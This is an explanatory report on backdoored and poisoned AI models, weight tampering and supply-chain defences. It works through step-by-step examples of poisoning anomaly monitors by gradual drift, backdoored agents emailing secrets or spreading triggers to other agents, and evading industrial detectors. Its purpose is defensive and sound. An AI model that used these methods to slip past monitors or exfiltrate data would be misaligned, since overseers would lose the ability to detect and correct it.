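| Backdoored filter, assistant makes its own check | 95% | 5% | 20% | 9.5 |
| Backdoored filter, clerk sees only the assistant's summary | 95% | 30% | 90% | 257 |

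The backdoor makes fraud almost 50 times as likely, although the filter can't make payments. How far the error spreads depends mostly on how much the components rely on each other's output. The assistant passes on the filter's errors if it checks invoices less carefully after a "safe" result, but it stops most of them if it checks every invoice the same way regardless of the result.

The clerk's approval is useful only if the clerk has information that the models haven't filtered. A busy clerk has little reason to reject an invoice described as routine in a model's summary. A list of suppliers' bank accounts, kept by people who don't use the models, would be a better check. If this check missed 2% of the fraudulent payments, the 57 payments in the second row would fall to about one.

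Speed matters because people can't stop a chain of events until they notice it. If the company removed the clerk and the system made a fraudulent payment every 30 seconds, it would make 40 payments before an alarm went off 20 minutes later. If the bank held each payment for an hour, it could still cancel them all.

An error can also multiply when models send messages to one another. Let R be the average number of further harmful messages that one harmful message causes. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first message, is

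$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

If each assistant that obeys a harmful message forwards it to five others, and each recipient obeys with probability 10%, then R, the average number of new messages each message leads to, is 0.5, and the outbreak ends after about two messages on average. At 30%, R is 1.5, and the tenth round alone would contain about 58 messages, as long as enough assistants were left to receive them.

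Clean models obey such messages only because they follow instructions in text, so deleting the messages ends the problem. But if all the assistants run the same backdoored model, one of them may be able to write the trigger for the next. The chance that an assistant obeys would then be close to the attack success rate. At a rate of 90%, R would be 4.5. A company that uses one model throughout therefore has the same common weakness as a car that uses one model for both cameras.

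Restricting the form of a model's output can also limit the damage. An email filter that can output only "safe" or "unsafe" can let through an email it should block, but unlike a model that outputs free text, it can't add an instruction.

### Inherited flaws and later tampering

An attacker can compromise a model after the deployer has received a clean copy. Kaplan points out that anyone who can write to the machine where a model is stored can replace the weights with a backdoored version or, on some systems, add a small set of weights in front of them. Lazarus works the same way. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), an attacker could gain this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models that a company trains itself are also exposed.

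If an attacker edits the weights before the developer releases them, every deployer inherits the backdoor, and Herpig's claim applies. If the attacker edits one deployer's copy, only that deployer is affected and can restore the original. To tell which has happened, the deployer can record the file's cryptographic hash at delivery. This is a short number that is practically certain to change if anyone alters the file. If the hash of the running model still matches, nobody has edited the stored file since delivery. The model may still contain a backdoor, but it would have been there when the model was delivered.

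Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, so a deployer who has adapted a model needs to compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuning tends to alter weights broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to very few. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights of each of 100,000 neurons by a distance of 1, and an attacker moves those of ten neurons by 50. The total distance, the square root of the summed squares, is about 316 for the fine-tuning and 158 for the attack, so the attack looks like the smaller change. The largest change to a single neuron reveals the attack, because it is 50 for the attack and only 1 for the fine-tuning.

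Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edited neurons, though reliable detection required the original weights. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that Microsoft's account gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He also argued that catching experimental edits doesn't prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. An attacker could, for instance, spread the change over more neurons.

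An attacker who can overwrite a model on a company's server can often do other damage there. They may still benefit from putting a backdoor in the model, because ordinary security tools don't check for one and the model may later run on machines with more permissions than the server that stored it.

### The record of real incidents

Malicious code has caused harm in real incidents, including the confirmed theft of files from people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds, but almost all the evidence for harm through model weights comes from laboratories. Kaplan's email reached no one, and the Lazarus agent was running a test. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was "no public evidence" that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model, and Kaplan found no public evidence that any state supplies its laboratories with ready-made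 backdoors.

The absence of reported cases is only slightly reassuring, because a successful backdoor is hard to find and unsafe code looks like an ordinary mistake. If ten widely used models had backdoors and each had a 10% chance of being discovered and reported, the chance of no reports would be 0.9^10, or 35%. But attackers may also have had little reason to poison a model if they could already get into networks with stolen passwords or malicious packages.

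Kaplan offers a precedent from cryptography. In 2006, NIST approved a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency. Two of its constants could be related by a secret number, and anyone who knew that number could predict the generator's output. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a backdoor was possible. In 2012, someone changed one of the constants in Juniper's firewalls, which let them exploit the weakness themselves. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden had strengthened suspicions of a backdoor. Kaplan doesn't claim that the whole story is proven, but trusted products contained the suspect constants for about seven years, even though there were only two numbers to check, whereas a language model has billions.

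## When deployed systems feed data back into training

In most of the attacks described so far, training had finished before anyone used the model, so a compromise could spread only from training to deployment. Many systems also send data from deployment back to training. A car maker might use images from its customers' cars to train the next version of its model, and some programs adjust themselves to each day's data. If an attacker controls one of the sensors, its false readings can distort both the model's current decision and what it learns.

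With online learning, the model changes inside the deployment environment. With scheduled retraining, the developer collects data from deployed systems, trains a new version elsewhere and sends it to every customer, so false readings from one site can affect all the others. With federated learning, many devices each train a local copy of the model and share the resulting changes to the weights. Herpig cites research indicating that an attacker who compromises one device may be able to compromise the shared model.

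### A network monitor that learns what is normal

Herpig describes a monitor that company B develops and company C installs on its network. The monitor might learn that 80% of the computers are on before 9 a.m. on weekdays and that half of them open a popular news site between 1 and 2 p.m. At 4 a.m. one Saturday, all the computers come on at almost the same time and start sending large amounts of data to the internet. This pattern is new to the monitor, so it texts the security staff.

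An attacker who plans to act on a Saturday night could prepare by switching on a few more computers every Saturday, until the monitor treats a busy Saturday night as normal. Herpig also mentions disabling the system that texts alarms to the staff. That is simpler, but it would stop every alarm, and the staff might notice when a routine test message failed to arrive.

Suppose the company has 1,000 computers, and about 20 of them are normally on at 4 a.m. on a Saturday. The monitor keeps a moving average m of this number and updates it each week with the new count x:

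$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,m + 0.2\,x$$

It raises an alarm if x is more than 1.5 times m, and leaves any count that raised an alarm out of the average. At first the threshold is 30, so 1,000 computers would certainly set off the alarm. But an attacker who always switches on as many computers as the threshold allows makes x equal to 1.5m, which gives

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,m + 0.2 \times 1.5\,m = 1.1\,m$$

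The average and the threshold therefore rise by 10% a week:

| Saturdays of gradual increase | Moving average | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 52 | 78 |
| 20 | 135 | 202 |
| 30 | 349 | 523 |
| 37 | 680 | 1,020 |

After 37 weeks, all 1,000 computers can come on without setting off an alarm. The attacker needs control of many computers by then, and a person looking at the whole year's figures would see the increase at once. The monitor misses it because it compares each Saturday only with an average that the attacker has already raised.

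The length of the attack depends heavily on the rule for setting the threshold. If the monitor allowed ten computers above the average instead of 50%, the threshold would still start at 30, but the average would rise by only two computers a week. The same attack would then take 485 weeks, or more than nine years.

### Stopping the drift

A limit on weekly change slows the attack without stopping it. If the average can't rise by more than 1% a week, the attacker needs 353 weeks, almost seven years. A limit on the total change stops the attack. If the average can't exceed 25 without the staff's approval, the threshold never rises above 37.5.

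The company can also use a fixed reference set, such as several Saturdays that the staff have checked. Suppose the count on those nights averaged 20, and the monitor now sets its threshold at 1.5 times the midpoint between 20 and the moving average. The attacker can push the moving average towards 60 but no higher, because at 60 the midpoint is 40 and the threshold is 60, so even the largest count possible without triggering the alarm no longer raises the average.

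Both safeguards cause false alarms when the company itself changes. If it hires a night shift of 200 people, the alarm will go off every week until someone approves a new limit or reference set, and that person must first check that the new figures are genuine. The reference set can also do harm if the attacker was already active when staff chose it, because the monitor would treat the attacker's activity as normal.

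### Conflicting results from industrial plants

Researchers have tested gradual poisoning on detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants such as waterworks. A controller reads the sensors and operates pumps and valves, so an attacker who makes a full tank look empty can make the controller keep filling it until it overflows. The detector is meant to flag a reported water level that doesn't fit the other readings.

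The detectors in these studies were autoencoders, neural networks that compress a set of readings and then try to reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. In the later studies, the detector raised an alarm if

$$\min_{k}\,\max_{i}\,\left|\hat{x}_{k,i} - x_{k,i}\right| > \tau$$

where x is the reading of sensor i at time k, x̂ is its reconstruction and τ is the threshold. In words, at every moment in a short period, at least one reading must differ from its reconstruction by more than τ. To poison the detector, the attacker supplies slightly false readings before each retraining, so that the reconstruction moves towards the false level that the attacker wants to report later.

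Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that such a detector was hard to poison. They used the SWaT dataset, which records 51 sensor readings and machine states every second at a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. It covers seven normal days and four days with 36 attacks. Ten of the attacks involved false sensor readings of a kind the detector could model well. By poisoning it, they couldn't hide any of these ten at full size, but they could hide reduced versions of four. They then blocked three of the four by giving the detector two more related signals, and the last by halving the threshold.

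A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reported success with seven of the same ten attacks. The two set-ups compare as follows:

| | Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020 | Kravchik and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Full knowledge of the detector; false readings reach the controller and the detector alike | The same, with control of one sensor |
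| Detector | Autoencoder that takes 2 time steps at once | Autoencoder that takes 2, 10, 20 or 30 |
| Attack data | Recorded attacks, some at reduced size | Similar attacks, simulated on normal data |
| Measure of success | No alarm during the attack or on normal data | The same |
| Result | 0 of 10 at full size | 7 of 7 with 2 time steps, 6 of 7 with more |

The attacker's access and the measure of success were almost the same in both studies, so they don't explain the difference. Neither does the number of time steps, because the 2020 detector used two, which was the easiest setting to poison in the 2021 study. Extra signals can't be the whole explanation either, because for two of the attacks both studies gave the detector the same four signals, but poisoning failed in 2020 even for small versions of the attacks and succeeded in 2021.

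The attack data are the most likely reason. In one recorded attack, the false water level reached 1.814 on a scale where the training data ran from 0 to 1. In the 2021 simulations, the false reading never differed from the true one by more than the width of the normal range. Kravchik and colleagues had to simulate the attacks because the dataset doesn't include the true water levels during the recorded ones. They changed one sensor's readings in otherwise normal data. In the recorded attacks, the plant had also reacted to the false level, which may have made those attacks easier to detect. The two studies also trained their detectors somewhat differently, and nobody reran the recorded attacks in the new set-up, so this explanation is an inference.

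The 2020 result therefore doesn't show that such detectors resist poisoning in general, and the 2021 result doesn't show that an attacker could have hidden the recorded attacks.

### A plant that reacts

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) added tests on a simulated chemical plant because recorded data can't respond to an attacker as a working plant does. In the simulation, 20 controllers adjust the process whenever readings change. Poisoning was much harder there because the controllers' reactions altered other readings and could set off the detector, and the false readings meant for retraining could shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to train one extra model to predict how the other readings would respond and another to predict shutdowns.

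With this help, they carried out all four attacks they had designed, using between four and 11 stretches of false readings. Each attack caused a shutdown. In three cases the poisoned detector raised no alarm, and in the fourth it raised one just before the shutdown, when the attack was already over.

This attacker knew everything about the detector. When the researchers prepared false readings for an autoencoder and used them against a different type of neural network, the attack failed in all 70 tests, which used artificial signals. The readings did weaken the second detector, but not enough to hide the attack. Keeping a detector's design secret may therefore help a little, but a state-backed attacker might well discover the design.

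The time an attack takes also helps the defender. Many of the attacks on artificial signals needed several times as much false data as the original training set contained. During a long attack, ordinary changes in the plant can undo the attacker's work, and a human operator has more chances to notice something wrong.

Kravchik and colleagues also tested three defences:

- On the SWaT data, they could lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Lower thresholds required more false data and made some attacks impossible.
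- Giving the detector more time steps at once usually had a similar effect. Going from one step to 40 reduced its detection score on SWaT only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.824 out of 1.
- Two detectors with different numbers of time steps were harder to poison than either alone. To hide one artificial attack, the attacker needed eight stretches of false data against the first detector, five against the second and 62 against both together.

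Like the limits on the network monitor, the water-plant defences work by reducing what an attacker can do without setting off an alarm. But these experiments are four to six years old and used small networks, so a current detector might do better or worse.

Detectors like these have to keep learning. Kravchik and colleagues cite tests on two datasets recorded at the same plant at different times. Normal behaviour had changed so much between the recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data. Retraining it on the newer data solved the problem.

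### Whether frequent retraining repairs a model

A developer who retrains a model every week might argue that no compromise can last longer than a week. This is true only if the update replaces whatever carries the compromise, which may be the data, the weights that training starts from or the tools:

| Type of update | Training data | Starting weights | Training and build tools |
|---|---|---|---|
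| Online learning | Adds new data, keeps the influence of the old | Keeps | Keeps |
| Fine-tuning on new, checked data | Replaces | Keeps | Keeps |
| Retraining from scratch on the old data | Keeps | Replaces | Keeps |
| Retraining from scratch on new, checked data | Replaces | Replaces | Keeps |
| The same, with tools from a trusted source | Replaces | Replaces | Replaces |

Reused poisoned data can plant the same backdoor in a model trained from scratch. Old weights or altered tools can also carry the backdoor over. A developer who doesn't know where the compromise came from can trust only the update in the last row, and only if the checks on the data and tools were good enough.

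Herpig points out that an attacker inside the training environment can alter data after it has passed quality checks. A developer who reuses archived files for each update should therefore verify that nobody has changed them since those checks.

A compromised model can also produce new poisoned data. To save money, a developer may let the current model label the images used to train the next one. Suppose the current model has a backdoor that makes it read stop signs with a certain sticker as speed-limit signs. If the new images include 1,000 stop signs with that sticker and the backdoor works 90% of the time, about 900 of them will get the wrong label. A new model trained from scratch on these images could learn the backdoor, even if the developer has deleted every poisoned image from the original training set. An attacker would have to put stickers on enough signs, but wouldn't need access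 to the developer's computers.

More frequent retraining can help an attacker. If the developer always trains on the last two years of data, one poisoned batch goes into 24 versions of the model with monthly retraining and about 104 with weekly retraining. In online learning, more frequent updates can also shorten an attack. The attack on the network monitor took 37 updates, which meant 37 weeks because the monitor updated its average once a week. If the monitor applied the same rule every night, the attack would take 37 nights.

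## What a deployer can still do

A deployer who cannot prove that a model is clean can still decide whether to install it, what it may do, how closely to watch it and when to replace it. The deployer can do all of this without finding the backdoor in the weights, although replacing a model is easier after seeing the backdoor operate.

### Refusing a doubtful model

A deployer might refuse a model because a scanner flags it, or because nobody can say where it came from. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, advised around 2022 that assessing a model requires deep knowledge of its origin, its training data and who had access to it. A provenance record contains this information. For a fine-tuned model, it would list the original model, the source of each dataset, the versions of the libraries and compiler, the people who could alter any of these, and a cryptographic hash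 of every file.

The record is useful only if the file it describes is the file the deployer received. Digital signatures establish this:

1. The publisher computes the hash of the finished file.
2. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key.
3. The deployer computes the hash of the file that arrived and checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. If anyone has changed even one weight since the signing, the check fails.

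In *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) propose signing open models with Sigstore, which is already used for open-source software. A Sigstore user logs in with an ordinary account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and leaves an entry in a public log. Publishers therefore don't have to guard a key for years, and they can search the log for signatures that someone else made in their name.

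In the PyTorch incident, an installer that accepted only packages signed by PyTorch would have rejected the malicious torchtriton package. Signing doesn't help, however, when a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it. The signature shows who released the file and that it hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the training was clean. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), notes that a valid signature on a dataset likewise doesn't show whether the data was changed before publication. An attacker can also sign a malicious model under their own name, so the deployer still has to decide which publishers to trust.

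Meiklejohn and colleagues also want publishers to be able to prove properties of the datasets they used. A proof that training used one particular dataset would expose a cloud provider that had secretly added examples to a customer's data. It wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents that were in the dataset from the start.

The Australian guidance also recommends reproducible builds, in which the publisher releases the components and instructions, and users build the model themselves and compare checksums. For a large model this means repeating the training, which few deployers can afford, and small differences in how processors round numbers can change the result. A matching checksum also doesn't rule out a backdoor from poisoned data, because training on the same data would reproduce it. A rebuild is better at detecting edits the publisher made to the weights after training.

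Many useful models come without full records, so a deployer who rejects them all may have few left to choose from. Anyone who accepts such a model on incomplete evidence needs other protection.

### Input filters and purification

A deployer can check each input before acting on the model's answer to it. Reese and colleagues list two such approaches. Sample rejection blocks suspicious inputs, and input purification alters inputs so that a trigger stops working. Both limit a backdoor's effects but leave it in the model.

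A well-known filter for images is STRIP, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019. It exploits the fact that a strong trigger keeps forcing the attacker's label even when the rest of the picture changes:

1. Blend the incoming image with each of several clean images.
2. Give every blend to the model and record the probability of each label.
3. Calculate how uncertain the model is about the blends, on average.
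4. Reject the incoming image if this uncertainty is below a threshold.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_{n,k}\log_2 p_{n,k}$$

where N is the number of blends and p_{n,k} is the probability that the model gives to label k for blend n. If the model divides its probability evenly among four labels, the entropy is 2. If it gives one label 99% and another 1%, the entropy is only 0.08, which is suspicious for a picture that mixes two unrelated scenes.

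Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and traffic signs. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, the filter let through fewer than 1% of triggered ones. These results are good, but they come from small images and from triggers that work on almost any picture. A trigger that works only on stop signs could escape, because blending in other pictures may disrupt the combination of sign and trigger that activates the attack. The model's predictions then become uncertain, as they do for clean images, and the filter lets the image pass.

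Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe described a purification method, Februus, in 2020:

1. Work out which region of the image influenced the label most.
2. Cut that region out.
3. Fill the gap with a plausible continuation of the picture, using a generator trained on clean images.
4. Classify the repaired image.

On a stop sign, the method would ideally replace the sticker with plain red. In every reported test, attack success fell from 100% to nearly zero, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The method works better on small patches than on triggers spread over the whole picture, such as the traces left by a particular camera. The generator is also a trained model, so the deployer has to ask where it came from.

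In a car, purifying an image has an advantage over rejecting it. If a filter rejects every image of a stickered stop sign, the car no longer misreads the sign, but it doesn't detect it either. If purification repairs the image instead, the car may still recognize the sign and stop.

For a language model, the deployer could have a second model rephrase each request. This would probably remove a trigger that is a rare string, but not one that depends on meaning, such as the confidential research data in Kaplan's experiment. If the trigger is the length of the input, splitting long documents into short pieces would defeat it, though the model would then answer without seeing the whole document.

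### One trigger in a million

A filter with good test results can still be useless as an alarm if triggers are rare. Suppose one input in a million contains a trigger, and the filter catches 95% of triggered inputs but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. For every million inputs, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and catches 0.95 triggers on average:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 999{,}999}{0.95 \times 1} \approx 10{,}500$$

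The filter would raise about 10,500 false alarms for each trigger it caught. If the system handles a million inputs a day and each alarm takes a minute to check, 21 people would have to work eight hours a day to find about one trigger a day. For half the alarms to be genuine, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean input in a million.

Requiring two filters to agree helps if they make independent mistakes. With the same rates for both, the pair would catch 90% of triggers and raise about 110 false alarms for each one caught. Two filters that use similar methods will often be wrong about the same inputs, so the real improvement would be smaller.

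The burden also depends on what happens after an alarm. If flagged inputs go to a slower but independent system instead of a person, 1% of users get a slower answer and nobody has to read 10,000 alarms. This works only if the independent system can do the job, which is realistic for sorting email but less so for open-ended writing.

Alarms also become more informative when an attack produces many of them in one place. At the junction with 2,000 cars a day, a filter that judged each car's view of the sign once would raise about 20 false alarms on a normal day. With a trigger sticker on the sign, it would raise about 1,900 alarms. A single alarm is almost no evidence of an attack, but this increase would be hard to miss if the cars reported their alarms to someone. This doesn't help against a single email containing a trigger.

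### Watching outputs instead

The payload can be easier to notice than the trigger. Suppose an agent takes a million steps in a month, and 300 of them contact an internet address that is new to the company. A rule that flags new addresses would raise 300 alarms, compared with about 10,000 for the input filter, and would catch any payload that has to reach a server the company has never used. The rule would miss a payload that stays inside the company or sends data through a service that employees use every day.

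A deployer can also run a second model of different origin and compare the answers. The Australian guidance recommends this, along with periodic tests of the live model against expected or historical results. However, if two models are each wrong on 3% of ordinary inputs, and rarely on the same ones, they will disagree on nearly 6%, which is more false alarms than the filter raised. Repeating old tests is a good way to notice gradual drift in an online-learning system, but it won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the tests.

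### Limiting what the model can do

A deployer can reduce the harm without noticing anything, by denying the model abilities that its job doesn't require. Each limit costs some speed or usefulness:

| Payload | Possible limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An agent emails secrets to an outsider | Allow email only to approved addresses | Someone must approve each new correspondent |
| An agent downloads and runs a program | Allow downloads only from an approved list | Some repairs wait for a person |
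| A model writes vulnerable code | Require an independent scan and a human review | Software takes longer to release, and subtle flaws can still pass |
| A classifier approves a fraudulent loan | Check large loans without using the model | Honest applicants wait longer |
| A classifier misses a stop sign | Slow down at every junction, whatever the classifier reports | Every journey takes longer |

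The limits in the first two rows are the strongest because the software can forbid something that the payload needs but the agent's ordinary work may not. Kaplan's assistant could not have emailed research data to a stranger if its email tool had accepted only colleagues' addresses. A loan classifier is harder to contain, because approving loans is its job and a fraudulent approval looks like any other. The deployer has to check the classifier's decisions using information the model hasn't supplied.

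Human approval works in both situations but takes a lot of time. If an agent makes 400 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes three hours and 20 minutes. If only 20 of those requests send data outside the company or delete something, the person can review just those in ten minutes, and will probably read them more carefully. The company then relies on its software to sort the requests correctly, so the sorting rule should not come from the model.

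A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, which is too fast for a person to approve its braking in time. The safeguards therefore have to be automatic, and people have to make their decisions earlier, when they set the speed limit for uncertain situations.

*Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020) recommends that governments encourage a baseline of resiliency measures for high-risk uses, on top of ordinary security and fail-safes. Resiliency measures matter because a fail-safe may only stop the system. A car can often stop safely, but a waterworks or a hospital has to keep working. A company that has dismissed everyone who could do the task without the model may have to keep using a model it distrusts.

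### From suspicion to a replacement

Suppose a company's repair agent tries to download a program from an unknown address, and the network blocks it. The company has to act before it knows whether the agent has a backdoor or is a clean model that followed an instruction hidden in something it read.

The deployer should first isolate the agent by cutting its network access and revoking its passwords and access keys. A compromised agent may have copied these keys earlier, so taking the agent offline isn't enough. People or a simpler program then take over the agent's work.

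The company then saves the exact weights that were running, the compiled program, the logs and everything the agent had read before the attempt. That input may contain the trigger, which would make the backdoor much easier to remove. Staff who immediately fine-tune the model or delete the file may destroy their best clue.

Investigators can replay the saved input in a sealed copy of the system, then repeat the test with a model from a different source. If both models attempt the download, an instruction hidden in the input is the more likely cause. If only the suspect model does, investigators can delete parts of the input until the behaviour stops, which narrows down the trigger. This evidence isn't conclusive, since one clean model may be more likely than another to follow hidden instructions.

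Rolling back to an earlier version is quick, but it helps only if that version predates the compromise. Once investigators know the trigger, they can test old versions with it. Each test can halve the candidates for the first bad version, so four tests are enough to find it among 16 versions, provided the latest is known to be bad and the backdoor stayed in place once it appeared. However, a version that passes may still carry the backdoor in a dormant form, as some models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did before fine-tuning.

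Rollback is harder for systems that learn continuously. A few recent backups aren't enough to restore the network monitor that an attacker misled over 37 weeks. If the company keeps backups for four weeks, even the oldest one tolerates almost 700 computers coming on at 4 a.m. on a Saturday, compared with 30 before the attack.

The company needs to find where the flaw entered to know what to replace. If comparing the model with the delivered file shows that someone tampered with it after delivery, a fresh copy from the supplier is enough. Otherwise the flaw probably came with the delivery, unless the company's own compiler added it. Before retraining the model, the supplier must find out whether the flaw lies in the data, the starting weights or the tools.

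The last task is to warn others. A supplier knows its paying customers, but the publisher of an open model may not know who has downloaded, adapted or shared it. Those users need the hashes of the affected files, the dates and as much about the trigger as investigators can safely share. Publishing the trigger would help defenders test their models, but it would also help attackers exploit models that nobody has fixed. Herpig recommends a specialised process for disclosing vulnerabilities in machine learning, especially in open tools, libraries and datasets. Such a process would let investigators warn developers before the public.

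A deployer may have no clean version to go back to, for instance because every version was trained on the same poisoned web text. Changing supplier doesn't help if the new supplier's model was built from the same original model or trained on the same text. A sealed device may have no update channel, so its maker has to recall it. If owners return 90% of 500,000 recalled cars, 50,000 cars with the backdoor are still on the road. A customer who rents a model may be unable to go back to an older version because the provider no longer offers it. The customer can then do little except stop using the model and either wait for the provider to fix it or find another provider.

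### Duties and advice

Much of the official guidance on these measures is voluntary. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists possible defences for each class of attack and, according to the OECD, assesses their limitations. *AI Data Security*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, recommends digital signatures, provenance tracking and trusted infrastructure. The NSA considers it particularly relevant to US defence organisations and their suppliers.

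The October 2025 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate is the most useful of the three to a company buying a model. It recommends file formats that cannot run code, the fewest permissions the job allows, and contracts that grant audit rights and assign responsibilities. It also cites research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, a figure that is hard to reconcile with the shortage of documented cases. If the figure is based on self-reports, it is weak evidence, because poisoning is hard to recognise and easy to confuse with bad data.

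The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for only some systems, and most of those duties do not apply yet. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, including by data poisoning and model poisoning. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the protective measures need only be appropriate to the risks and circumstances. No test can prove that an ordinary neural network is free of backdoors, so a supplier could probably meet this standard and still deliver a system that contains one.

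The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, biometrics and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November 2026, reports no later change and notes that the dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready.

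| Source | Who should act | What they should do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, CISA and partners, Australian Signals Directorate | Developers and deployers | Check origins, protect data, monitor systems | Advice |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make them resilient, including to poisoning | Duty from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and inform deployers | Duty from the same dates |
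| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor use, assign competent human overseers, keep logs, suspend a risky system | Duty from the same dates |

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer who has reason to think that a system presents a serious risk must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. The provider is the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. When it learns of a serious risk, Article 20 requires it to investigate the causes at once, together with the deployer who reported the risk, if a deployer reported it. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a backdoor that stays inactive for years, so a careful deployer would keep the important logs longer.

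The Act leaves out many systems in which a backdoor could do harm. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own safety legislation, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same category. An office assistant or coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can send email or run commands. High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

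Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many agents, have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. The summary is far too coarse to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also discusses Article 55, which adds a cybersecurity duty for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

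The 2026 regulation strengthened a rule directly relevant to inherited flaws by allowing fines for breaches. The rule, Article 25, requires many suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider. It exempts most free and open-source components, the ones a deployer is most likely to have downloaded from an unknown publisher. To learn of a compromise in those components, or in any system outside the Act, a deployer has to arrange notification by contract or follow the publisher's announcements.
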